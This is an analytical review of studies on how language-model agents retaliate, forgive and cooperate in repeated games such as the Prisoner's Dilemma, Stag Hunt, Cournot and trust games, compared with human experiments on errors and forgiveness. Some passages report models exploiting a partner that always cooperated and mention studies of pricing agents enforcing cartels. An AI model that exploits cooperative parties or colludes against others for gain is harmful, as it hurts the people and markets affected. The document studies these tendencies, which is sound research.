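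The result was more consistent than the one in the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4 matched the alternating partner in half the rounds under all nine combinations of letters and currency, including those with coins. When the researchers gradually changed the payoffs so that GPT-4 had more to gain from the other option, it switched to choosing that option every time but still did not alternate.

When GPT-4 preferred football and played against a script that always chose ballet, it chose ballet in six rounds out of ten. When the roles were swapped, so that GPT-4 preferred ballet and the script always chose football, GPT-4 chose ballet in every round and scored nothing. The incentives are the same in both versions, so something about the labels or the player's position must have affected its choices.

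Retaliation has little use in the repeated Battle of the Sexes because players can take turns. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) lists turn-taking among the game's Nash equilibria, with both players keeping to the schedule whatever has happened before. A player who departs from the schedule gets nothing in that round, so no further punishment is needed, and each player does best to continue with the schedule after a missed turn.

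Some later models coordinate better. In the repeated games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the end, GPT-4o reached a moderate level and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Affonso used the same payoffs and included an alternating partner, but he pooled six games to get his coordination rates of 0.62 to 0.85. One of those games is matching pennies, in which one player wins by not matching, so readers cannot tell from the pooled rates which models learned to take turns.

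### Broken promises in the Stag Hunt

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), groups of four models played a Stag Hunt for five rounds. Everyone earned 10 points if all four hunted the stag. Anyone who hunted hares earned 3, and a stag hunter earned nothing if even one other player hunted hares. Before each round, every player broadcast one word to the group. In each trial, the researchers replaced one model, chosen at random, with a script that always broadcast "stag" and hunted hares.

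Their strict measure counts a model as retaliating permanently only if it hunts hares in every round after the first betrayal, so a single return to the stag rules it out. The next table shows totals of the published counts. The first column covers four-player games with three different line-ups of models, and the second covers separate runs with groups of two to six.

| Model | Permanent switches, four players | Permanent switches, two to six players |
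|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 45 of 45 | 68 of 68 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34 of 34 | 40 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 of 17 | 8 of 14 |
| GPT-4o | 27 of 27 | 10 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11 of 44 | 0 of 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 13 | 2 of 62 |

GPT-4o's first figure overstates its response to betrayal because it includes 12 of those 27 trials in which the model hunted hares from round one, before anyone had betrayed it. The second figure comes only from groups of five and six, where the model was much more likely to return to the stag.

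In the first line-up, Mixtral and DeepSeek earned 2.42 points per round and Qwen and Llama earned 0.45. A player who trusts the group in round one and then hunts hares earns nothing once and 3 points four times, an average of 2.4, which is close to what Mixtral and DeepSeek earned. Qwen and Llama's average of 0.45 means they hunted hares in only about 15 per cent of rounds and earned nothing in the rest.

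Switching made sense for each of the other players because the betrayer kept hunting hares, so they could not earn the 10 points whatever they chose. In general, hunting the stag is worthwhile only if the chance that everyone else will do the same is above 30 per cent.

It was also caution more than punishment. A hare hunter earns 3 points whatever the others do, so the honest players had no way to hurt the betrayer. This fits Mixtral's written reasoning in one trial, where it identified the player who had lied and then chose hares as the safe option. In another trial, after four betrayals, Qwen noted that one player had always hunted hares but thought the repeated promises might show growing trust.

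Qwen and Llama may have overlooked the betrayal rather than forgiven it. El Mir and colleagues say that the agents detected it within a round, but across all the experiments only 16 to 21 per cent of these two models' explanations mentioned a betrayal, compared with 88 to 92 per cent for Mixtral and Claude Sonnet.

None of the trials included a betrayer that lied once and then kept its word. The closest was a script that had a 50% chance of hunting hares in each round. The three honest players would have averaged 5 points per round if they had always hunted the stag, and 3 if they had always hunted hares. They averaged 2.37, because some gave up on the stag while others kept trying. With a one-time betrayer, a single player who switched permanently to hares would score 7 points fewer in every round when the others were ready to hunt the stag, and the others would score nothing in those rounds.

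### Retaliation by degrees

In all these games a player must either cooperate or not. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, used a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and every extra unit lowers the price for all of them. With two agents producing x₁ and x₂, each earns

πᵢ = 15xᵢ − xᵢ(x₁ + x₂).

If both players produce 3.75, each earns 28.1, the most that both can earn. But the best reply to 3.75 is 5.625, which earns 31.6 and leaves the other player with 21.1. If each player produces its best reply to the other, both produce 5 and earn 25. The incentives therefore resemble those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that a player can choose how strongly to retaliate.

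Two agents running on Google's Gemini Pro moved from 5 to 3.75 by round five through small concessions. The researchers then controlled one agent's moves for two rounds.

| Round | Gemini's quantity | Controlled agent's quantity | Gemini's payoff | Controlled agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, mutual cooperation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| 6, injected betrayal | 5 | 5.625 | 21.9 | 24.6 |
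| 7, conciliatory move | 3.75 | 2.5 | 32.8 | 21.9 |

Gemini retaliated for one round and then returned to cooperation. Retaliating by producing 5 earned it only 0.1 less than the best possible reply to 5.625 and reduced the betrayer's payoff by 7 points. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemini would have gained by continuing to refuse cooperation. Against a partner that went back to 3.75 and stayed there, producing 5 would have earned it 3.1 more per round than cooperating.

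The controlled agent did more than resume cooperation, however. By producing only 2.5, it gave Gemini 4.7 points more than mutual cooperation would have, about three quarters of what Gemini had lost in the round before. The test therefore can't show whether Gemini would have forgiven a partner that simply returned to 3.75, as the one-time defector does. (The conciliation consisted of a move, not an apology in words.)

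The timing is also unclear. Yao and colleagues report each response in the same round as the move that prompted it, although the agents are supposed to choose simultaneously. If Gemini chose 3.75 before it saw the conciliatory move, that move can't have caused its return to cooperation.

The instructions may also have contributed. In a related game about sharing a resource, the researchers told the agents to match a cooperative opponent and to punish an exploitative one in the next round. If the model in the Cournot game had similar instructions, it was following them when it retaliated briefly.

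The result comes from the only perturbed run reported, so it shows that a model can retaliate briefly and recover, but not how often it does. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) describes a stronger design for agents that set prices. Partway through a game, the experimenters copy the market and both agents, make one agent undercut the other in the copy, and compare the next six periods with those in the undisturbed original. They do this three times in each of 40 sessions, for 120 comparisons. They count the other agent's response as punishment only if it is statistically significant and makes the undercutting unprofitable.

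### Chicken and trust games

There is little direct evidence for Chicken. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) includes Snowdrift, which has the same order of payoffs. In 583 of 600 pairs of Qwen agents, both players changed their move after every round. They were evidently following a fixed cycle rather than retaliating, because Qwen pairs did the same in 591 of 600 games of Harmony, where cooperation is best whatever the other player does. In 88 per cent of the alternating Snowdrift pairs, both agents yielded in one round and clashed in the next, which earns less than taking turns to yield.

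Affonso does not report how models responded to aggression in Chicken, but 20 of his 25 models had risk-taking scores below 0.09. The score is based on how often a model chose to drive straight. Models that swerved so often can't have been retaliating for long.

Trust games provide better evidence of lasting damage. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had three copies of a model and a scripted teammate solve puzzles together over a series of games. An agent could pay one coin to check a teammate's answer, or save the coin and risk elimination for submitting a wrong answer. In one condition, the scripted teammate failed in the first game and was reliable in the next ten. The table compares this with a teammate that was always reliable, and with agents that had no memory of earlier games. It omits two smaller models because they built little or no trust even in a reliable teammate.

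| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Checks, always reliable | Checks, one early failure | Coins per game, always reliable | Coins, one early failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 3.39 | 2.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 | 3.08 | 2.86 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 | 3.80 | 3.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 | 3.79 | 2.53 |

Claude Sonnet checked a teammate that had failed early no more than one that had never failed. Opus and GPT-5.1 regained most of their trust, while Gemini checked as much as if it had no memory of the ten reliable games. Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the scripted teammate's puzzle after two failures in a row, compared with 24 per cent when they were four games apart.

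The teammate's failures were errors that brought it no advantage, so a model might treat a deliberate betrayal more harshly. Even so, lasting suspicion seems to have reduced Gemini's earnings. Its average fell by 1.26 coins per game, and losing everything in the one failed game would explain only about 0.34 of that.

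## Why does punishment persist once it has begun?

A model that keeps defecting after one betrayal may do so for profit, because the other player doesn't retaliate. It may have wrongly concluded that the other player is hostile. Or its prompt may contain so many defections that it continues the pattern. More than one of these explanations can hold in the same game, but they lead to different predictions.

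| Explanation | What else the model should do | What should end the punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | Defect against a partner that has never defected | Retaliation by the other player |
| Misjudgement | Take the other player to be more hostile than it is | A correct view of the other player |
| Long record | Defect more as the prompt shows more rounds of defection | A shorter record, or one with fewer defections |

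Older evidence is mixed on whether models keep defecting for profit. GPT-4 never exploited a partner that always cooperated, but it defected in every round when told the schedule of a partner that defected only once. GPT-4o kept defecting against a cooperator even when this earned it nothing extra. A long record of past rounds can't explain how GPT-4 began refusing to cooperate, because by round three its prompt showed only one betrayal and one defection of its own.

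### Reading a model's view of its opponent

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* reports on 250 thirty-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma played by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model played fifty games against each of five scripts: always cooperate, always defect, random, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt gave a 70 per cent chance of another round.

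To track the model's view of its opponent, the researchers split its reasoning into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the reasoning off and asked the model two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies the opponent was using, and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each option, and they call the probabilities for the first question the model's "belief".

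Before reasoning, the model usually had a poor idea of which opponent it was facing. Its belief settled about 40 per cent of the way through the reasoning against the constant cooperator, but 88 per cent through against tit-for-tat. Its choice of move settled only near the end. Against all five opponents, its belief tended to change before its chosen move did.

That order suggests that belief drives the choice, but something else in the reasoning could have shifted both. The researchers' one intervention was to delete sentences from the reasoning one at a time. Removing some of them changed the model's predictions for later sentences, so the written reasoning does affect what follows, but this doesn't prove that a wrong belief keeps the model defecting.

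### Turning on a partner that never defected

The model also defected against the constant cooperator, which had given it nothing to punish. In one game, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in the remaining 23. Across the fifty games, its average probability of defecting rose from 60 per cent in the first ten rounds to 98 per cent in the last ten.

Here the model correctly concluded that the other player always cooperated, and by the last ten rounds it was practically certain of this. In one round that the researchers examined closely, it took about 34 sentences to reach that conclusion and only about five more to decide to defect. Averaged over all rounds against this opponent, its probability of defecting rose from 27 per cent before it reasoned to 83 per cent afterwards.

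The profit explanation predicts this, and misjudgement can't account for it. It also means a model's defections after a betrayal needn't be punishment, because this model would probably have defected anyway. By contrast, *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) describes a model that usually defected in the first several turns to raise its score, then tended to switch to cooperation as its opponent cooperated.

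### Mistaking tit-for-tat for always defect

Profit explains much less of the defection against tit-for-tat, which does retaliate. Cooperating with it for all thirty rounds earns 90 points, while defecting throughout earns 34. Yet the model's average probability of defecting rose from 55 per cent in the first ten rounds to 73 per cent in the last ten.

Tit-for-tat never defects first, so the model must have started all of these conflicts. Once the model defects repeatedly, tit-for-tat does the same, and the ten-round window fills with mutual defection. An always-defect opponent would produce the same record. The model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for always-defect, to which the best reply is to defect. When it identified tit-for-tat correctly, it tended to cooperate.

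Part of the mistake comes from the experiment's design. A full history would show that the opponent opened with cooperation, which rules out always defect (though not grim trigger), but the window discards that evidence after ten rounds. The researchers note that assigning a low probability to the true strategy is not always an error of inference.

But the model also reasoned its way from correct answers to wrong ones. In 94.6 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds where its reasoning ended on the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier. In round ten of one game, the model was almost certain that its opponent was playing tit-for-tat until it revisited a defection the model itself had made in round three. Within about eight sentences, it no longer held that belief, and its probability of defecting was rising. Overall, reasoning lowered the model's probability of cooperating with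 tit-for-tat from 71 to 35 per cent.

As the games went on, the model wrote fewer sentences expressing confusion, whether or not it had identified the opponent correctly. A likely reason is that acting on a wrong belief produces evidence that seems to confirm it. If the model expects defection, it defects, a tit-for-tat opponent defects in return, and the next prompt contains one more round that fits the belief.

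Only cooperating could produce evidence that the model is wrong about its opponent. Suppose it cooperates for two rounds and continues only if the opponent responds. With a 70 per cent chance of another round, the model loses 1.7 points on average if the opponent always defects and gains about 3.7 if the opponent plays tit-for-tat. The test is therefore worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 32 per cent. A model that has come to assign a high probability to an opponent that always defects will put the chance of tit-for-tat lower than that, so it never runs the test.

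Other models also become slower to update their estimates of an opponent. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated games with varied payoffs. They trained simple statistical models to read each language model's estimate of its opponent from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. They then compared each update with the one required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small.

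In round fifteen, the opponent's first and most recent moves were the easiest to recover from Llama's activations. A betrayal in round one might therefore stay prominent in the activations long after the opponent has started cooperating, though nobody has tested whether this affects the decision to forgive.

Sobotka and colleagues also provide causal evidence that belief affects play. When they altered the models' activations to represent a different view of the opponent, the models' choices moved towards those that fit the new view in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, which is a weak effect. The same experiments suggest that the models do not carefully maximise points, because in about 95 per cent of games a model would have scored more by playing the best reply to the belief represented in its own activations.

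### Cooperation as the visible history grows

*The Memory Curse* tests the remaining explanation, that a long record of defections dominates the model's choice. Seven open models played copies of themselves in four games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a trust game. Matches could last up to 500 rounds. The researchers told each model that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round, and asked it to maximise its long-run total and give its reasoning. They varied how many past rounds the model saw, from none to 80, and ran each setting three times.

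In the Prisoner's Dilemma, five of the seven models almost always cooperated when they saw at least one past round. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves for the other two and for all seven in the Trust Game.

| Game and model | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 99 | 92 | 85 | 36 | 23 | 17 | 12 | 21 |
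| Prisoner's Dilemma, Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 94 | 96 | 94 | 91 | 85 |
| Trust Game, Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 0 | 51 | 46 | 45 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Trust Game, GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 16 | 29 | 22 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Trust Game, GPT-OSS-120B | 3 | 83 | 93 | 99 | 99 | 58 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Trust Game, Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 100 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 33 | 46 | 8 | 7 |
| Trust Game, Llama 4 Scout | 2 | 39 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 21 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
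| Trust Game, Mistral 7B | 15 | 22 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 39 | 38 | 38 | 35 |
| Trust Game, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 5 | 100 | 98 | 94 | 92 | 90 | 99 | 99 | 98 |

Without any history, a model can't respond to its partner's behavior, and most models defected heavily. A short history allowed cooperation, but lengthening it often undermined that cooperation. The researchers report a decline in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, including Mistral in the Trust Game, where cooperation fell by only three percentage points as the visible history grew from two rounds to 80.

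These rates don't measure forgiveness directly. The models didn't face a scripted opponent that betrayed them, so a low rate could mean that they started more conflicts or that each conflict lasted longer. The rates also don't show how a model treats a partner that has gone back to cooperating, because both players often ended up defecting.

### Gemma 3 12B in the Trust Game

In this game, each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only the first player defects, it gets 20 and the second gets nothing. If only the second defects, it gets 6 and the first gets 2. So in a single round, the second player earns more by cooperating if the first cooperates, but the first earns more by defecting whatever the second does.

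With no earlier rounds in view, Gemma defected. Its reasoning was based on a guaranteed 10 points for cooperating, although cooperating earns only 2 if the other player defects. With two rounds in view, it responded to a defection by switching to cooperation to try to break the pattern. With 80 rounds in view, its reasoning in round 256 cited the other player's repeated defections, and it defected too for a steady 4 points.

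Matching a partner that will never change is sensible, but Gemma gave up very easily. One attempt at repair loses at most 4 points, while a return to mutual cooperation gains 6 more points in every later round. With about 99 more rounds expected, an attempt that could restore cooperation for good is worth making even if its chance of success is below 1 per cent.

The excerpts show the behaviour clearly but not its cause. The attempt at repair comes from round three, when only two rounds had been played, so a model allowed to see 80 would have seen no more. The averages are better evidence. When the number of visible rounds rose from two to 80, Gemma's cooperation fell from 51 to 10 per cent and its average score fell from 8.6 to 5.2 points a round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, Gemma cooperated 3 per cent of the time with no history and in every round at all the other lengths, so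 a long history alone isn't enough to stop it cooperating.

### Changing what the record contains

A longer history lengthens the prompt and adds evidence about the partner. To separate these effects, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the Trust Game prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table shows the percentage of cooperation under three histories.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds only | 78 invented rounds, then 2 real |
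|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 10 | 51 | 84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 | 29 | 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 51 | 97 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2 | 45 | 88 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 38 | 45 |

This is the study's strongest causal result because the prompt length stayed the same, so the change in content must have raised cooperation. Every model also cooperated more when it saw the invented rounds than when it saw only two real rounds, so the invented rounds did more than remove old defections. Models seem to continue whichever pattern fills the record, whether cooperation or defection.

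The experiment doesn't show how the record has this effect. A model might copy the pattern without judging its partner, or it might reasonably infer from 78 cooperative rounds that the partner is trustworthy. A long record could therefore work by leading the model to misjudge its partner, as it appears to against tit-for-tat.

In another test, an agent that saw two rounds of history played one that saw 80. The agent with the longer history cooperated less in all five models tested. With Llama 4 Scout, it cooperated 4 per cent of the time and its partner 32 per cent. In the published results, only the second player has the long history, and its payoffs differ from the first player's, so its role may have affected the gap. In the three-player public goods game, where all players have identical payoffs, the result varied more between models. When one GPT-OSS-20B agent with a short history played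 two with long histories, it cooperated 38 per cent of the time and they cooperated 5 per cent. For Llama 4 Scout, the difference was less than one percentage point.

Written reasoning makes the decline worse in some cases. With 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 7 per cent of its moves when it reasoned first and in all of them when it answered directly, the largest difference in the study. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation still fell to 25 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Gemma hardly cooperated in the Trust Game except when three rounds were visible, an exception with no obvious explanation.

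The researchers attribute the decline to a loss of forward-looking reasoning, but the evidence for this is weaker. As the visible history grew from two rounds to 80, GPT-OSS-20B used less than half as many cooperative words, such as "trust" and "mutual", and slightly fewer defensive words. The drop in cooperative words could be a result of the breakdown in cooperation, since a model stuck in mutual defection has less cooperation to write about.

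They also trained Mistral 7B further on 1,751 samples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 35 to 100 per cent in the Trust Game and from 85 to 100 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The training clearly caused the change, but it may have taught the model to cooperate rather than to reason ahead, because 98 per cent of the samples selected for this style of reasoning ended in cooperation. Training a second copy on cooperative samples without the forward-looking reasoning would help to show whether the reasoning mattered.

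### From small open models to large ones

Much of this evidence comes from open models because researchers need access to a model's internals to read or alter its activations. Among these models, larger size prevented cooperation from collapsing only in some cases. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the Prisoner's Dilemma at history lengths where GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation collapsed, but in the Trust Game its cooperation fell almost as low as the smaller model's. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, about a quarter the size of GPT-OSS-120B, kept cooperating.

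The gap between belief and action may matter less in stronger models. Sobotka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, mostly chose the best reply to its stated beliefs in games with two options, although the gap reappeared in games with three. A model that acts more reliably on its beliefs would exploit a harmless partner more consistently if its only goal were to maximize points. It would also do more damage if it mistook a tit-for-tat player for a hostile partner.

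However, not all larger models tend to exploit the other player. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 93 per cent of the other player's cooperative moves, and who developed a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size was. The behaviour of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model is therefore a poor guide to how larger models behave.

Some evidence suggests that the record matters in a large closed model too. GPT-5 became far less likely to forgive when Pal and colleagues showed it two rounds of its own punishment instead of one. The other player had cooperated in both rounds, so the extra round added no sign of hostility. It did add a second defection by GPT-5 that had earned 5 points, so either the points or habit could explain why GPT-5 continued to punish.

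## Does saying that the other player makes mistakes restore cooperation?

Akata and colleagues ended GPT-4's permanent retaliation by telling it that the other player can sometimes make mistakes. GPT-4 still defected in round two, after the other player's single defection, but it started cooperating again in round three. This response could be rational, and people also forgive more in games where moves sometimes go wrong. But the result comes from one version of one experiment on a 2023 model, and it doesn't show whether GPT-4 reasoned about accidents.

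### What the sentence changed

Akata and colleagues don't report scores for this game. If GPT-4 cooperated in every round from the third onwards, it made the same moves as tit-for-tat. Its score would then have fallen by 16 points, from 90 to 74, while its partner's would have risen by 64, bringing the joint score from 100 to 148. The researchers were looking for this kind of trade.

The sentence shortened GPT-4's punishment but did not prevent it. It changed GPT-4's response to DC but not its response to CD.

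GPT-4 defected throughout when the researchers told it that the other player would defect only once, so expecting cooperation can't be what made it forgive. Only the mention of mistakes suggests that the other player may not have meant to defect.

### When a defection is probably an accident

Suppose a player's intended move flips with probability ε, and that before the round you think the other player means to cooperate with probability p. You then see a defection. There are two ways it could have happened:

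- The other player meant to cooperate and the move flipped, which has probability pε.
- The other player meant to defect and the move came out as intended, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − ε).

The probability that the defection was an accident is the first of these divided by their sum:

P(meant to cooperate | defected) = pε / (pε + (1 − p)(1 − ε)).

If moves never flip, this is zero and every defection is deliberate. The table gives the result for other error rates.

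| Prior chance that the other player means to cooperate | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

A defection is more likely to be an accident than a choice only when p is greater than 1 − ε, meaning that the other player's chance of choosing defection is lower than the error rate. When errors are rare, an accident is therefore the likelier explanation only if the other player is very likely to choose cooperation. With p at 0.95, a defection is probably an accident if one move in ten goes wrong, but probably deliberate if only one in a hundred does.

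If many rounds remain, a player who wants points can gain by forgiving a defection, even one that was probably deliberate. With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, a player who cooperates with someone who defects again gets 0 points instead of 5 for one round. Refusing to cooperate can start a run of mutual defection, in which the player gets 5 points instead of 8 every round.

The one-time defector betrays GPT-4 in round one, when GPT-4 has seen nothing that would justify a high p, so GPT-4's retaliation in round two is reasonable. The other player's cooperation in round two is new evidence. Suppose GPT-4 thinks that the other player either always means to cooperate or always means to defect. One defection and one cooperative move are equally likely from either type, because each would have made exactly one error, so the probability that the other player means to cooperate returns to p. With p at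 0.95 and ε at 0.01, this probability falls to 0.16 after round one and is back at 0.95 after round two.

A player who reasons this way would defect in round two and cooperate in round three whenever p is between one half and 1 − ε. GPT-4 made the same moves, but so would tit-for-tat, which involves no inference, so the match is weak evidence that GPT-4 was estimating intentions.

A selfish player should forgive an accidental defection only if it expects the other player to respond to how it is treated. Even if the other player means well, defecting scores higher than forgiving when that player will cooperate whatever happens.

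### Two agents that both infer intentions

Mahadew and Shock built this kind of inference into simulated agents that are not language models. Each agent keeps a probability for what both players intended, updates it after every round and gradually learns how its opponent reacts. It chooses moves partly for the points and partly for what they would reveal. The researchers compared it with an otherwise similar agent that treats every move as intended. They ran each condition 30 times, with games of 5,000 rounds and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

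Two agents that inferred intentions cooperated well when errors were rare, but their cooperation collapsed as the error rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent. The second column below is the agent's learned estimate of the chance that a cooperating partner will still mean to cooperate in the next round. The last column is the most mutual cooperation possible if both players always meant to cooperate.

| Error rate | Chance for one round | Chance for five rounds in a row | Actual mutual cooperation | Maximum possible |
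|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.79 | 80% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.61 | 60% | 81% |
| 15% | 0.76 | 0.26 | 25% | 72% |

Confusing accidents with hostility did not cause the agents' cooperation to collapse. They planned five rounds ahead, and at all three error rates they could attribute up to two defections in five rounds to error. A partner that meant to cooperate throughout would defect no more than twice at least 97 per cent of the time, while a hostile partner would do so less than 3 per cent of the time.

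The conflict begins when an accidental defection leads one agent to retaliate on purpose. The other agent correctly infers that the retaliation was deliberate and retaliates too. Both then expect less cooperation, so they retaliate more quickly after the next accident. Accurate inference makes the conflict worse here because the defections that follow the first accident are deliberate.

At intermediate error rates, some pairs kept cooperating while others broke down, which the averages don't show. The actual cooperation rates are very close to the five-round chances, but Mahadew and Shock acknowledge that three error rates are too few to establish the relationship.

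Tit-for-tat is a steadier partner because its strategy never changes. Mahadew and Shock report that agents that inferred intentions had a consistent advantage against it at every error rate. The advantage may be small, because in the shorter runs they used to choose settings, both kinds of agent averaged 2.57 points a round against tit-for-tat when 10 per cent of moves flipped. The comparison also favours the agent that infers intentions, because they gave it the true error rate.

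The benefit largely disappeared in the Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator and the reason for a defection matters less.

GPT-4's partner never retaliated, so an unnecessary punishment could not set off a cycle of retaliation, and only GPT-4 was told about mistakes. A much harder test would pair two language models that both know about errors and whose moves actually go wrong.

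### People in games with real errors

Akata and colleagues took the idea from an experiment with people. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 participants play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas for money at Harvard. After each round there was a 7/8 chance of another. A computer flipped each intended move with a probability of 1/8, 1/16 or zero, depending on the session. Participants knew the probability and learned when their own move had been flipped, but they saw only the move the other player ended up making, not the one they intended.

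The researchers compared all three error rates in the version with the greatest benefit from cooperation, where T, R, P and S were 8, 6, 0 and −2. The table covers the last four games of each session. The last three rows are estimates of how many participants used each strategy. Tit-for-two-tats defects only after two defections in a row, and tit-for-three-tats only after three.

| Percentage | No errors | 1 in 16 | 1 in 8 |
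|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated after the partner's first defection | 42 | 77 | 66 |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19 | 47 | 32 |
| Cooperated, all rounds | 78 | 82 | 59 |
| Used grim trigger | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Used tit-for-tat | 14 | 4 | 7 |
| Used tit-for-two-tats or tit-for-three-tats | 0 | 66 | 29 |

The first row is what Fudenberg and colleagues call leniency. The second is closer to what GPT-4 did. It covers players who cooperated at the start and later suffered a defection while cooperating, and shows how often they returned to cooperation after a round in which they had defected themselves.

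Errors made people more willing to do both, but the larger change was that most of them stopped punishing a first defection. Many said afterwards that they had assumed it was an error. GPT-4 still punished a first defection, and its moves resembled tit-for-tat, which few people used when errors were possible.

This difference would matter if the other player's defection had been a real accident. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat but defects by mistake in round one of a ten-round game with Akata and colleagues' payoffs. If the player keeps cooperating, the player earns 72 points and the partner 82. If the player also uses tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting and each earns 50, which is no more than the player would earn with grim trigger. GPT-4's single retaliation did no lasting harm only because the scripted partner did not respond to it.

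Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that when one move in eight was flipped in the human experiment, the lenient strategy tit-for-two-tats earned 29.7 points a game against the actual mix of participants, compared with 24.0 for grim trigger and 21.0 for always defecting. Even so, about 23 per cent of participants seem to have always defected. The researchers think that many of them never cooperated often enough to learn that cooperating earned more.

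The possibility of error gives a player a reason to forgive only if restoring cooperation is worthwhile. In another version with the same 1/8 error rate, T, R, P and S were 3, 1, 0 and −2, so cooperation brought much less benefit. Participants cooperated after only 29 per cent of first defections, and after punishing, they returned to cooperation 15 per cent of the time. Always defecting was the most common strategy and earned the most.

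The human result has held up so far. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one replication of *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, done by Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and records it as successful.

### Showing people what the other player meant

If people forgive because they suspect an accident, they should rely on the other player's intentions once they can see them. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) tested this in *It's the thought that counts* by showing participants both the intended and the actual move. The experiment kept the 1/8 error rate and the 7/8 chance of another round. The table gives the percentage of cooperation in the last four games.

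| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions shown | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0, −2 | 32 | 60 | 49 |
| 8, 6, 0, −2 | 59 | 75 | 78 |

Showing the other player's intended moves restored cooperation to roughly the level of games without errors. When the other player's intended and actual moves had differed in the previous round, 82 per cent of decisions matched the intended move.

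Knowing the other player's intention did not make every participant lenient. With the lower payoffs, about a quarter of participants seem to have played a version of grim trigger that ignored accidents but punished a deliberate defection for ever. Another 15 per cent or so used a strategy that treated accidental defections like deliberate ones, but punished only after two in a row.

Rand and colleagues also ran a small test of wording alone. They gave 96 people one of two descriptions of a game in which a player chose to cooperate but a defection resulted. One description called the cause an error, while the other presented the choice as a lottery between two outcomes. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who read about an error rated the bad outcome as less intentional (2.27 on average) than people who read about a lottery (3.33). This supports the idea that mentioning errors changes how people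 judge a bad outcome, but the test did not measure whether they would cooperate afterwards.

Akata and colleagues describe the 2012 experiment as showing that people forgive more when told that others sometimes make mistakes. They omit the important detail that the computer actually flipped some of the participants' moves. Participants knew the error rate, saw when their own moves were flipped and had about ten games to learn how to respond. GPT-4 got one general statement about mistakes, with no error rate, and played against a script that defected by design. Its game also had a known last round, whereas the human games were open-ended, as Akata and colleagues note.

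### An inference or a hint?

GPT-4 may have inferred that the betrayal was an accident, or it may have taken the sentence as a hint that the experimenter wanted it to be lenient. People who mention a partner's mistakes usually want some allowance made for them, and a model trained on human writing could learn that association without working out any probabilities. GPT-4's answers were single tokens, so they contain no reasoning that could help distinguish the two explanations.

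They do lead to different predictions, which researchers could test by changing the sentence or the opponent.

| Change to the experiment | If GPT-4 infers an accident | If GPT-4 takes a hint |
|---|---|---|
| State an error rate of 1% instead of 10% | It forgives less readily | It forgives as before |
| Have the opponent defect five times in a row | It stops making excuses for the opponent | It keeps returning to cooperation |
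| Say that mistakes only ever turn a defection into cooperation | It does not forgive | It may still forgive |

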